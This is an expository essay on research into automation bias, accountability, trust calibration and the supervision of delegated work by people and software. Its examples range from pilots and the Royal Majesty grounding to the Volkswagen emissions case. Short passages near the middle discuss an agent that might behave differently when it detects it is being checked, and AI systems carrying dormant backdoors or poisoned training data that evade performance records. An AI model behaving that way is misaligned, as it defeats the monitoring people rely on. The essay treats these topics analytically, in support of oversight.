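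The first experiment also provided some evidence that responsibility was involved. Students with the aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they gave these ratings after the session, so some may have been explaining errors they already suspected they had made.

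### Students and pilots

If people overlook errors because they have left the responsibility to the aid, making them accountable should help. Earlier research had found that many biases weaken when people expect to justify their judgements to others, but psychologists did not know whether this would hold for people operating equipment. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported two studies of simulated flight, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported the same association in two samples, probably from the same programme of research.

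These results concern people who *felt* accountable. Experiments that *made* people accountable had different results for students and pilots. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that assigning accountability to some pilots made no significant difference to their performance on simulated flights in modern, highly automated cockpits. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did better, whichever group they had been in.

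One possible explanation is that professional pilots are already accountable. They answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, and an interview with a psychologist adds little to that. Students taking part for course credit start with almost no accountability, so the same instruction changes their situation far more. Another is that accountability did help the pilots somewhat but the study could not detect it. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, especially when pilots vary a lot.

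I would not put much weight on the finding that pilots who felt accountable did better. The researchers looked for it after their planned comparison had failed, and it may only show that careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. Suppose ten careful pilots make one error each and ten careless pilots make three each. Eight of the careful pilots and three of the careless ones say they feel accountable. Those eleven average about 1.5 errors and the other nine about 2.6, even though feeling accountable has no effect in this example and an airline would not reduce errors by telling its careless pilots to feel that way.

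Making people accountable therefore worked once, with students doing a task that was new to them. This is some evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, but weak support for relying on it with professionals, the people who most often supervise dangerous machinery.

### Warnings about errors

Skitka also tested whether having a second person present guards against over-reliance, using 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. She varied their training as well. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they *must* check them. A third group also had to check, but their training explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

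The second person made no difference, and nor did the prompt. Here are the average numbers of wrong instructions that participants followed, out of six:

| Training | Errors of commission |
|---|---|
| Can check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Must check, and explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation had a clear effect. It cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual training, but did not reduce errors of omission. That makes sense, because an instruction from the aid gives people an occasion to check. To avoid errors of omission, they have to keep watching the gauges even when the aid is silent, and people are bad at this kind of vigilance.

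A more recent experiment found a similar pattern with AI. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose between job applicants using a dashboard that summarised an AI system's analysis of the applications. One group received only general information about the system. Another was also told that the system could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. Within each group, some participants saw highly aggregated data, with each applicant's information condensed into a summary, and others saw more detail. The researchers measured how intensively participants checked.

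People who had learned about system errors checked more but, to the researchers' surprise, people who had learned about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation and might partly reflect more conscientious people doing both.

This experiment doesn't contradict the 1990s one with students, because being responsible for a decision is different from having to justify it. *Check the box!* separates the two, and the researchers told participants only that they were responsible. In Bovens's terms, the participants had a role but no forum to question them about it. Most people choosing between job applicants would assume that the choice was theirs, so they learned little from the message. The warning about errors, however, gave them a reason to open the detailed data.

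A vague warning is probably not enough, though. All of Skitka's students knew that the aid was imperfect, and many still followed it. Learning *how* people go wrong with such aids did help them. Similarly, a notice in Ruth's car reading "Driver assistance has limitations" would be less informative than "This system may follow old lane markings at roadworks". But Ruth already knows about the roadworks, so even the more specific notice wouldn't stop her using her phone.

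### Answering for what, and to whom

Skitka's accountable students expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance, and following a wrong instruction would have hurt both. A student who expected to justify only her work with the joystick would have had a reason to look at the gauges less. Accountability makes people attend to whatever they will have to answer for, so an employer who demands an explanation every time Ruth is late makes her more accountable but also makes her drive more dangerously.

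Rewards can fail in the same way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely on AI advice too much partly because designers set up the work with little incentive to think independently. In its experiment, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. If a bank paid its staff a fixed bonus each time they overruled an AI system, for example, they might overrule it even when it was right.

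The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review of the psychology of accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it encourages careful thought under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, and the audience should care about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. They should also not know what the audience thinks, because they tend to adopt its view if they do. A recruiter whose manager is proud of the AI system he has just bought can guess which decisions will be easiest to defend. Making her accountable to that manager could increase her automation bias.

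Accountability can change how people work with an AI system. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources in coordination with an AI agent (a program that acts on its own towards a goal). The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent than the others did. But sharing more does not mean checking the agent more, and whether sharing is a good idea depends on what the agent does with the resources.

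People may also misjudge how much responsibility others will let them shift to a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked observers to judge people who had received advice before acting selfishly or generously. When someone followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (an average score of 37.8) than to an AI one (35.7). The gap for generous advice was similar. Observers did not punish people any less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, so the two seem to work about equally well as excuses.

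### The means of checking

Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, where the information was always correct. Checking is harder for most people who work with AI systems. To check an AI system's summary of a long report, for example, you may have to read the report, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The second finding is what we would expect from research on trust. The first suggests that making corrections easier might reduce automation bias even if people's attitudes towards AI stay the same.

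Much of this research may exaggerate the problem, because it tests people who have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from participants having no incentive to review the advice properly. This would support making people accountable, but experts can also spot errors that others would miss, so the comparison can't separate motive from ability. Some of the pilots in the 1990s still showed automation bias, even though they had both expertise and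 a suitable task.

Designers have tried to make checking easier by having AI systems explain their answers. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who sorted items into price categories with advice from an AI system. Some of them also saw which features had led to each piece of advice. The study looked at cases where people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Seeing the system as more transparent directly made such cases less common. But it also increased people's trust in the system's competence and led them to attribute more responsibility to it, and both were associated with more such cases.

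This fits what Skitka's students said about off-loading responsibility almost thirty years earlier. Matschak and colleagues measured how people attributed responsibility but did not try to change it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether making those people accountable would have protected them. The experiment does suggest that giving users explanations to help them check may encourage them to feel that checking is no longer their job.

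Designers can also reduce errors by limiting what the person can do. For example, a control system might refuse any command that would cause a collision. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, explains that such limits can make the system safer but also reduce the overseer's control and weaken the connection between her actions and any crash. Organisations often appoint an overseer so that somebody is genuinely responsible, and the limits can undermine this. In extreme cases she becomes a scapegoat. Cummings raised a related worry in 2006, mainly about military systems, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She argued that an interface may erode accountability if it weakens users' sense that they are moral agents.

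I don't think this justifies leaving dangerous commands available so that someone can fairly be blamed for using them. If a designer can reliably prevent collisions, doing so matters more than having someone to blame. The organisation should then stop describing the overseer as responsible for collisions, and hold her accountable only for what she can still see and change.

This brings the fault back to designers and managers, whom Parasuraman and Riley had held partly responsible through their idea of abuse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise looks for the causes of automation bias in technical design and organisations as well as in users. For example, an employer might give a recruiter 200 applications an hour, or 18 seconds for each, with a score from an AI system on every one, and have her sign a form accepting responsibility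 for every decision. The form will make it easier to blame her when the system rejects a good candidate, but giving her fewer applications would do more to help her catch the mistake.

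## 1998 to 2010: trust as delegation, and whether control replaces it

Checking takes time, so anyone who hands over a task has to decide how much of the work to check. In the late 1990s, computer scientists met this problem when they designed software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user or for other programs without step-by-step instructions. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, wanted a theory of trust precise enough to build into such agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, described trust as a bet that carries some risk, and connected it to the state of mind behind delegation. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact.)

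Suppose Omar runs a small building firm. His bookkeeper, Lena, pays the suppliers' invoices, and he is thinking of giving the job to a program.

### From belief to delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, break trust down into beliefs. Omar needs four of them to trust the program with the invoices:

- Competence: the program can pay an invoice correctly.
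- Disposition: it will actually do so when an invoice arrives.
- Dependence: Omar needs the program, or is at least better off using it.
- Fulfilment: as a result, the suppliers will get their money.

Because Lena has a mind of her own, he can trust her only if he also believes that she intends to pay the invoices, won't change her mind, and thinks she can do it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone turn these beliefs into a degree of trust by multiplying together how certain the trusting person is of each part:

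trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the invoices arrive in a readable form. Suppose Omar is 90 per cent sure that they will and 80 per cent sure that the program can handle a readable one. If he assumes the program will run, he can drop the last two factors, and his trust is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the two figures were swapped, his trust would still be 0.72, but he should then look for a better scanner rather than a better program.

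This was their answer to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agreed that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. But a father who wonders whether a boy is safe company for his daughter asks his son what the boy is like instead of asking for a probability, because he needs reasons on which to base an estimate. The reasons also show what could be done to improve the odds.

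The multiplication is less convincing because it assumes that the factors are independent. People often give up sooner on work they are bad at, so ability and persistence may be correlated.

Trust comes in degrees, but Omar either hands over the invoices or keeps them. To decide, he must weigh his trust against what he could lose, and he may refuse to risk certain losses however unlikely they are. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage for this reason.

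Delegation is the last step. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use the word more broadly than usual, for any case where someone includes another agent's action in her own plan and leaves that part to the other agent. If Omar stops checking his yard gate at night because a neighbour's guard always checks it, he has delegated the job even though the guard doesn't know. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. Strict delegation requires an agreement, like the one Omar has with Lena.

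Omar can also choose how fully to specify the task. He can tell the program to "pay these six invoices today," which leaves it almost no choice, or just to "keep the suppliers happy" and let it decide nearly everything else. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the second approach open delegation. They think it is often unavoidable, because the person delegating may not know enough about local conditions to give exact instructions. But an agent with more discretion is more likely to do something its user didn't expect.

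### Who checks, and what they can do

Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for checking delegated work. When Omar delegates the payments, he can keep the checking for himself, leave it to whoever does the task, give it to a third party such as his accountant, or give it up altogether. They note that the choice may be implicit in people's roles or previous dealings. The payments can then easily go unchecked by accident, because Omar and the accountant may each assume that the other is checking them.

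Leaving the check to the program takes little effort, but a program that misreads a 1 as a 7 may make the same mistake when it checks. The check is more useful if it uses other evidence, for example by comparing the invoice with the original order.

Checking is only half of control as Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, understand it. The other half is intervention, which means acting on what the check has found. Control in the engineering sense is an ability, whereas they mean the acts of checking and intervening. They distinguish five kinds of intervention:

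| Intervention | What Omar might do |
|---|---|
| Stopping the task | Cancel tonight's payments |
| Substitution | Pay the remaining invoices himself |
| Correcting the delegation | Change the task, so that the program pays only part of each bill |
| Specifying or loosening the delegation | Give the program a fixed order of payment, or let it choose the order |
| Repairing the delegation | Leave the task alone but add a missing step, such as moving money into the account |

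The timing of Omar's checks determines which of these he can still use. If he reads a log of payments the next morning, he gets accurate feedback but can no longer stop any of them. Checking before each payment lets him use all five, but he has to be available every time. The approval settings in current AI agents are based on this kind of advance check.

### Control and two kinds of trust

If Omar trusted Lena completely, he would have no reason to check her payments. This suggests that control begins where trust ends. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept this only for what they call strict trust, which is trust in the agent's own competence and willingness. Broad trust is trust that the goal will be reached, through whatever combination of agent, circumstances and safeguards.

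Suppose Omar thinks Lena pays 90 per cent of invoices correctly, but wants 95 per cent before he will delegate. His strict trust in her is too low. He then asks the accountant to check her work, and expects him to catch six in ten of her mistakes in time to correct them. Omar now expects 96 per cent of invoices to be paid correctly (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.96). His strict trust in Lena hasn't changed, but his broad trust is now high enough for him to delegate.

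So control can make up for missing trust in the agent, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. Omar now depends on the accountant. If the accountant catches only two mistakes in ten, the figure is 0.92 and Omar shouldn't have delegated. He could have someone check the accountant too, but eventually he has to depend on a person or procedure that nobody is checking. He also needs to trust how Lena will behave under supervision, for instance that she won't hide the invoices she is unsure about.

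Control can also change how well Lena works. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish "pushing" control, which aims to prevent mistakes by influencing the agent, from safety control, which catches a mistake in time to prevent the damage. Lena may take more care when she knows that the accountant will check her work. She may also resent being checked, or become less careful because she expects him to find anything she misses. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that control can raise or lower an agent's reliability.

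This conceptual analysis doesn't predict which effect will be stronger. Research on managers and employees has found both. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) cite work that links combining trust and control to high commitment and performance, partly because people know what standard they have to meet, but they warn that some forms of control may undermine trust. The accountability experiments with students and pilots in the 1990s also had mixed results.

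### Machines that do not mind being watched

Castelfranchi and Falcone meant their full theory for agents with beliefs and goals. They thought that only such an agent can trust, but that it can trust or delegate to something that has neither. Most of the theory still applies if Omar replaces Lena with the program. He still needs to believe that the program is competent, that it will run, that he is better off with it and that the suppliers will get paid. Safety control also works the same way, since the accountant can catch a wrong payment whether Lena or the program made it, and Omar depends on the accountant just as much.

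The beliefs about intention and persistence have no obvious equivalent for a program, so Omar can ask instead whether it will keep running. The belief about self-confidence still applies, in an altered form, if the program gives each payment a confidence score. Omar then needs to know whether the program is right about roughly 90 per cent of the payments it scores at 90 per cent.

Pushing control mostly disappears. An ordinary payment program makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone reads its log, so threatening to inspect its work has no effect. Checking won't offend it or make it lazy either. But checking can still change its reliability by mechanical means. Its makers might improve it by using corrections to retrain it, and Omar may cause duplicate payments if he keeps interrupting it halfway through a batch.

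The people behind a machine know when someone is watching. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution so the cars would pass. Inspecting a supplier can therefore influence a machine's behaviour even where inspecting the machine cannot, and a machine's good behaviour under inspection is weak evidence if its maker knew what the inspection would look like.

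The old assumption that machines ignore their observers may not hold for later agents. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), from the same institute in Rome, argues that artificial agents need some ability to represent what others believe and want if they are to work with people the way people work with one another. An agent that could represent its user's beliefs might also represent whether the user was checking on it. Researchers would have to test whether it then behaved differently.

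### When checking is worth the cost

Castelfranchi and Falcone warn that people who trust too much check too little and fix problems late, while people who trust too little waste time on checks and get in the way of the work. They suggest that people stop gathering evidence about an agent when another piece would improve the decision too little to justify the effort of getting it. A similar rule works for deciding how much to check a task.

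Here is an illustration with invented figures. The program now pays the invoices and Lena checks them. Let *p* be the chance that the program pays an invoice correctly, *L* the loss from a wrong payment, *d* the chance that Lena catches a wrong payment in time, and *c* the cost of her check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong payment costs £1,000, Lena catches 60 per cent of them, and each check costs £20 of her time. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £30 on average, so it is worth doing. If the program is right 98 per cent of the time, a check saves only £12 on average, so Omar should let the payments through unchecked. Checking breaks even when the program is right about 96.7 per cent of the time.

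But *d* may not stay at 60 per cent. Operators in the milk plant monitored automation less as they came to trust it, and Lena may likewise open every invoice but read it less closely. Suppose her chance of catching an error falls to 30 per cent while the program stays at 95 per cent. A check now saves £15 and still costs £20, so Omar is worse off than if nobody checked. He might reasonably stop the checks, but he would do better to restore her attention, perhaps by giving her fewer invoices at a time, because at 60 per cent the same check would again save £30.

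A fall in *d* also makes the program look more accurate than it is. Of 1,000 payments, 50 are wrong, and Lena at first catches 30 of them. If Omar counts only the errors she reports, he will think the program is right 97 per cent of the time. Using that figure in the formula, he will calculate that the checks save him £18 and stop them, although they actually save him £30. Once her attention has slipped and she reports only 15 errors, the program appears to be right 98.5 per cent of the time. If she stops checking, it appears to make no errors until the suppliers complain. Omar can correct for this by dividing the reported errors by *d* (30 ÷ 0.6 = 50), but he first has to measure *d*, for example by having someone else recheck a sample of her work.

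The formula treats reliability as fixed, which is a better assumption for the program than for Lena, because being checked can change how carefully she works. Suppose each is right 97 per cent of the time when nobody checks. Checking the program saves £18 per invoice, less than the £20 it costs. If Lena pays the invoices instead, and the accountant's checks make her careful enough to be right 98 per cent of the time, the expected loss falls from £30 to £8 per invoice, a saving of £22 that makes the check worth doing. If she resents being checked and her accuracy drops to 96 per cent, the check saves only £14.

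If one wrong payment of £200,000 would close the firm, Omar may want Lena to check every large payment, regardless of the average saving. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory would allow for this because it includes a limit on acceptable damage.

### Trust as the absence of supervision

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is a state of mind that may lead to delegation. In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo (2010) instead defined trust by how agents choose partners and what happens as a result. She could leave out states of mind because she was considering programs without feelings that deal with one another, such as buyers and sellers on an automated market.

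The buying program calculates how trustworthy a seller is by dividing the seller's successful actions of the relevant kind by all its actions of that kind. A seller that has delivered 96 of 100 orders scores 0.96. The buyer compares this score with a threshold, which must be high enough that trusting the seller is better than the buyer doing the job itself. The seller's past orders may have come from other buyers, so a buyer can trust a seller it has never dealt with, much as people use online ratings. Two programs may still deal with each other if the seller has no record, but Taddeo does not count this as trust.

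If the buyer picks the seller because of its score, the purchase goes more easily, because the buyer saves the time and energy of doing the task or supervising it. Taddeo calls this feature of the purchase "trust". She writes the purchase of a good *g* by *A* from *B* as P(A, B, g), and trust as T(P(A, B, g)). Trust is thus a property of the relation between the two programs, somewhat as "easily" in "A easily buys g from B" describes the buying.

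She argues that if trust were a two-place relation, "A trusts B", anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronomer. That is a good objection, but the three-place relation that philosophers usually prefer avoids the problem just as well. Her theory is distinctive in claiming that a trustor shows trust by delegating without supervision.

Taddeo also proposes a way to measure it. If *x* is the share of its resources that the trusting program spends on supervising or replacing the other, from 0 to 1, the level of trust *y* is

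y = (1 − 2x)³

With no supervision, trust is 1. It falls to 0.125 when the program uses a quarter of its resources on supervision, and to zero when it uses half. Above half, trust is negative, which Taddeo counts as distrust, and it reaches −1 when the program uses all its resources. She allows other odd powers in place of the cube, to reflect how friendly the environment is.

An engineer can measure the formula's inputs, time and energy, in a running system. But the formula infers trust from behaviour, which is risky with people. When Ruth read her message and left the lane centring to steer, she spent no time or energy supervising it, so the formula would assign her the maximum level of trust in a system she distrusted. Taddeo built the formula for programs that are rational by design and supervise only as much as they assess as necessary. When she extends her definition to people, she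 requires the trusting person to consider the other trustworthy, so Ruth would not count as trusting the system.

### Can you trust what you supervise?

People often supervise someone they trust. A surgeon may think highly of a junior colleague and still watch her operate, because a mistake could kill the patient. If trust means delegating without supervising, then trusting someone while supervising them is a contradiction.

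Taddeo's formula is more lenient than that, since some trust remains until supervision takes up half of the available resources. But it still doesn't separate doubts about the agent from the size of the possible loss as reasons for supervising. In the illustration, Omar had no reason to check a program that was right 98 per cent of the time when a mistake cost £1,000. If a mistake costs £5,000, a check saves £60 and he should check every payment. His trust would then fall under the formula, even though his opinion of the program hasn't changed. Changing the power doesn't help, because the formula turns negative at the same point for every odd power. An agent that uses 60 per cent of its resources for supervision counts as distrustful whatever the possible loss.

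The definition later became stricter. *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) defines trust as delegation with little or no control over how the task is done. It uses "reliance", more narrowly than usual, for delegation that keeps some control, including the power to end the task.

Attackers can corrupt an AI system by tampering with the data it learns from, or plant a hidden trigger that leaves its behaviour normal until they use it. In one study cited by Taddeo and colleagues, adding 8 per cent of false data to a system that set drug doses could change the doses of half the patients by about 75 per cent. A system may perform very well while such an attack lies dormant, so its past record does not show how it will behave next. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that setting standards for "trustworthy" AI in cybersecurity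 is "conceptually misleading", because it encourages people to give up control they need. They want standards to require constant monitoring instead, with a second copy of the system running under controlled conditions so that engineers can notice when the two behave differently.

The recommendation is sound for systems that face attackers, and it doesn't depend on the definition. Omar's formula supports much the same recommendation, because even expensive checks are worth having if nobody can estimate *p* and the possible loss is a national power grid. Taddeo and colleagues concede that their requirements may cost too much for average commercial uses.

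The definition also groups together cases that call for different action. Omar might check a program because he thinks it is poor, or check one he thinks excellent because the payments are large. Taddeo and colleagues would call both reliance, but he should replace the first program and keep the second. A milder option is to treat trust without monitoring as the central case of trust and allow others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls trust without monitoring "paradigmatic" in its summary of a paper on medical AI. According to the paper, such trust is not currently justified in medicine, even when a system can explain its results, except possibly for some very simple uses.

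The surgeon's case is easier to explain with Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between strict and broad trust. She has strict trust in her colleague, and her supervision adds to her broad trust that the patient will survive. Her watching shows how much she has at stake, but someone would have to ask her to find out what she thinks of her colleague.

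## 2004 onwards: trust that matches what the system can do

Broad trust and safeguards can make up for a poor opinion of an agent, but a person still has to form that opinion, and it may be wrong. By 2004 researchers had many examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Lee and See, whose definition separates trust from reliance, brought these examples together in a model of what people base their trust on and how closely that trust matches what the system can do.

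### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, especially how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Suppose the lane centring in Ruth's car drifted at roadworks last week. That drift is part of its performance. Its process is to steer by painted lines, and it drifted because the camera detected two sets. Its purpose is to help an attentive driver on a clearly marked road. A driver who understands the process can predict trouble at roadworks without experiencing it. Someone who knows only the car's good record has no warning, and her trust is more fragile because she cannot tell whether one failure is a sign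 of many more.

People also take in this information in different ways. They can reason analytically from evidence, for example by estimating how often a system fails. They can also judge the system analogically, by its reputation or the category it belongs to, much as we trust an engineer because of her training. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted this.

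In the affective route, trust comes from feelings. An operator told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable once computers had distanced him from it. Lee and See think that feelings affect people's reasoning about automation more than reasoning affects their feelings. If they are right, publishing accurate reliability figures may do little to correct the trust that a reassuring display produces.

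### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose Sam's car warns him about pedestrians. It detects 98 per cent of them by day but only 60 per cent at night. He thinks the difference is much smaller:

| | By day | At night | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians the car detects | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
| Pedestrians Sam thinks it detects | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Sam's calibration is fairly good by day, when he undertrusts the system by 8 points, but at night he overtrusts it by 25. Lee and See define resolution as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Sam's resolution is also poor, because his trust hardly changes when the system gets much worse after dark.

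Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. If Sam assumes that a system that detects pedestrians also detects cyclists, his trust has low functional specificity. If he learns the correct figures for day and night but takes half an hour after dusk to start driving more carefully, his trust has good resolution but poor temporal specificity.

An average can hide these problems. If Sam meets half his pedestrians at night, the car detects 79 per cent of them overall. A driver who always assumes 79 per cent is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts the system by 19 points during the day and overtrusts it by 19 points at night, which could kill someone.

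The example also depends on asking Sam for a percentage. Most questionnaires ask people to rate their trust, and a rating of 85 out of 100 does not mean that someone expects the system to work 85 per cent of the time. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications on improving calibration and found that researchers' measures of it often limited what their results could show. The survey excluded studies that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with the system's ability, because an explanation that makes people trust a poor system more makes their calibration worse.

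### How reliance changes what people learn

In Lee and See's model, trust affects how much an operator relies on automation, her reliance affects what she sees of it, and what she sees affects her trust. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how well the automatic controller would have run it. This may be one reason trust did not fully recover in John Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurization study when the automation became more reliable. Automation that only provides information is easier to judge, because a person can compare its suggestions with her own observations before relying on it.

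The loop can turn a small difference in trust into a large difference in use. Suppose two operators both rate their self-confidence at 50 out of 100. One rates her trust in the controller at 52, so she switches it on, sees it work, trusts it more and ends up using it all the time. The other rates his trust at 48, so he stays on manual control and never uses the controller or finds out that it works.

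Trust doesn't rise and fall in proportion to reliability. Some studies found that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain level, but their estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent. A small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because an operator can learn to correct for a constant error.

The loop can also sustain overtrust, because operators who monitor a trusted system less may miss the faults that would have lowered their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies in the publications they surveyed, but the grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 shows how operators can miss such faults at work.

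### The *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10.25 the next evening, in clear weather, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

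Another alarm, a loud one, had usually sounded when the GPS signal was disturbed on earlier voyages. It went off if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. But the GPS unit was now using dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. The radar map used the same data and showed the ship on its planned track. That evening the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts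 reported unexpected red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

Lee and See's model explains much of this. The officers had good evidence of performance, since the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. They lacked information about process, because they probably did not know what the alarm compared. Their trust also had low specificity, since they trusted "the GPS" whether it was using satellites or dead reckoning, although they knew what the letters on the screen meant.

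The crew had plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it came from the GPS, so each plot on the chart seemed to confirm the last. They needed an independent source, and the ship had one in Loran-C, a radio navigation system that showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that evening and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

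Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, while the NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. The NTSB seems to have counted from the ship's departure, because only about 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of signal and the grounding.

### The designers' part in trust

Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, though it has none of its own. They place Barber's fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that others will put our interests first, under purpose. An officer who trusts an autopilot because of its purpose is partly trusting its makers. He expects them to have designed it for ships like his and to have explained where it stops being safe. If they explained this badly, they are partly responsible for his overtrust.

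The makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS unit and autopilot had different ideas of how the GPS should signal that it had lost satellite data. Raytheon designed its GPS unit to mark position data as invalid during dead reckoning. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to recognise those marks, because its designers expected a GPS unit without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. STN Atlas said it had known that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but not that the GPS would switch to dead reckoning. Each design was defensible by itself, but they were dangerous together, and somebody should have tested the combination.

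The autopilot's manual warned that if the system "performs faultlessly", the navigator might lose interest in overseeing it. It suggested that designers plan to automate the supervision before that happened. The warning is a weak defence for the maker, because it shows that the lapse was foreseeable. The cruise line also contributed to the accident. STN Atlas sold formal training, but the cruise line did not buy it, and no international rule required it to. The second officer had learned to use the bridge equipment during three weeks of on-the-job training.

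The NTSB divided the probable cause among the officers' overreliance, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. This finding concerns causal responsibility and does not settle how much each party was to blame, but it makes it hard to treat the officers' trust as purely their own failing.

Users may nevertheless believe that responsibility stays with them. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) let participants in a simulated pasteurization plant hand over the pump either to an automatic controller or to the same controller presented as another operator. When participants thought their partner was a machine, their trust was more closely related to whether they handed over the pump. One explanation, Lee and See report, is that people feel they keep ultimate responsibility when they work with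 automation but share it when they work with a person.

### The evacuation robot

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 later studies and grouped the influences on trust by source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the workload and how confident the person is that she can do the job herself. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including what she has seen it do.

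An experiment with a robot guide suggests that the situation can outweigh what people have just learned about a robot. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had 26 participants follow a robot to a room. The participants expected to read an article there and take a test on it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). For half of them, the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier.

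Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of only 13 people would contain no refusers about one time in twenty. The team also ran some smaller trials, with at most 16 people in total. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

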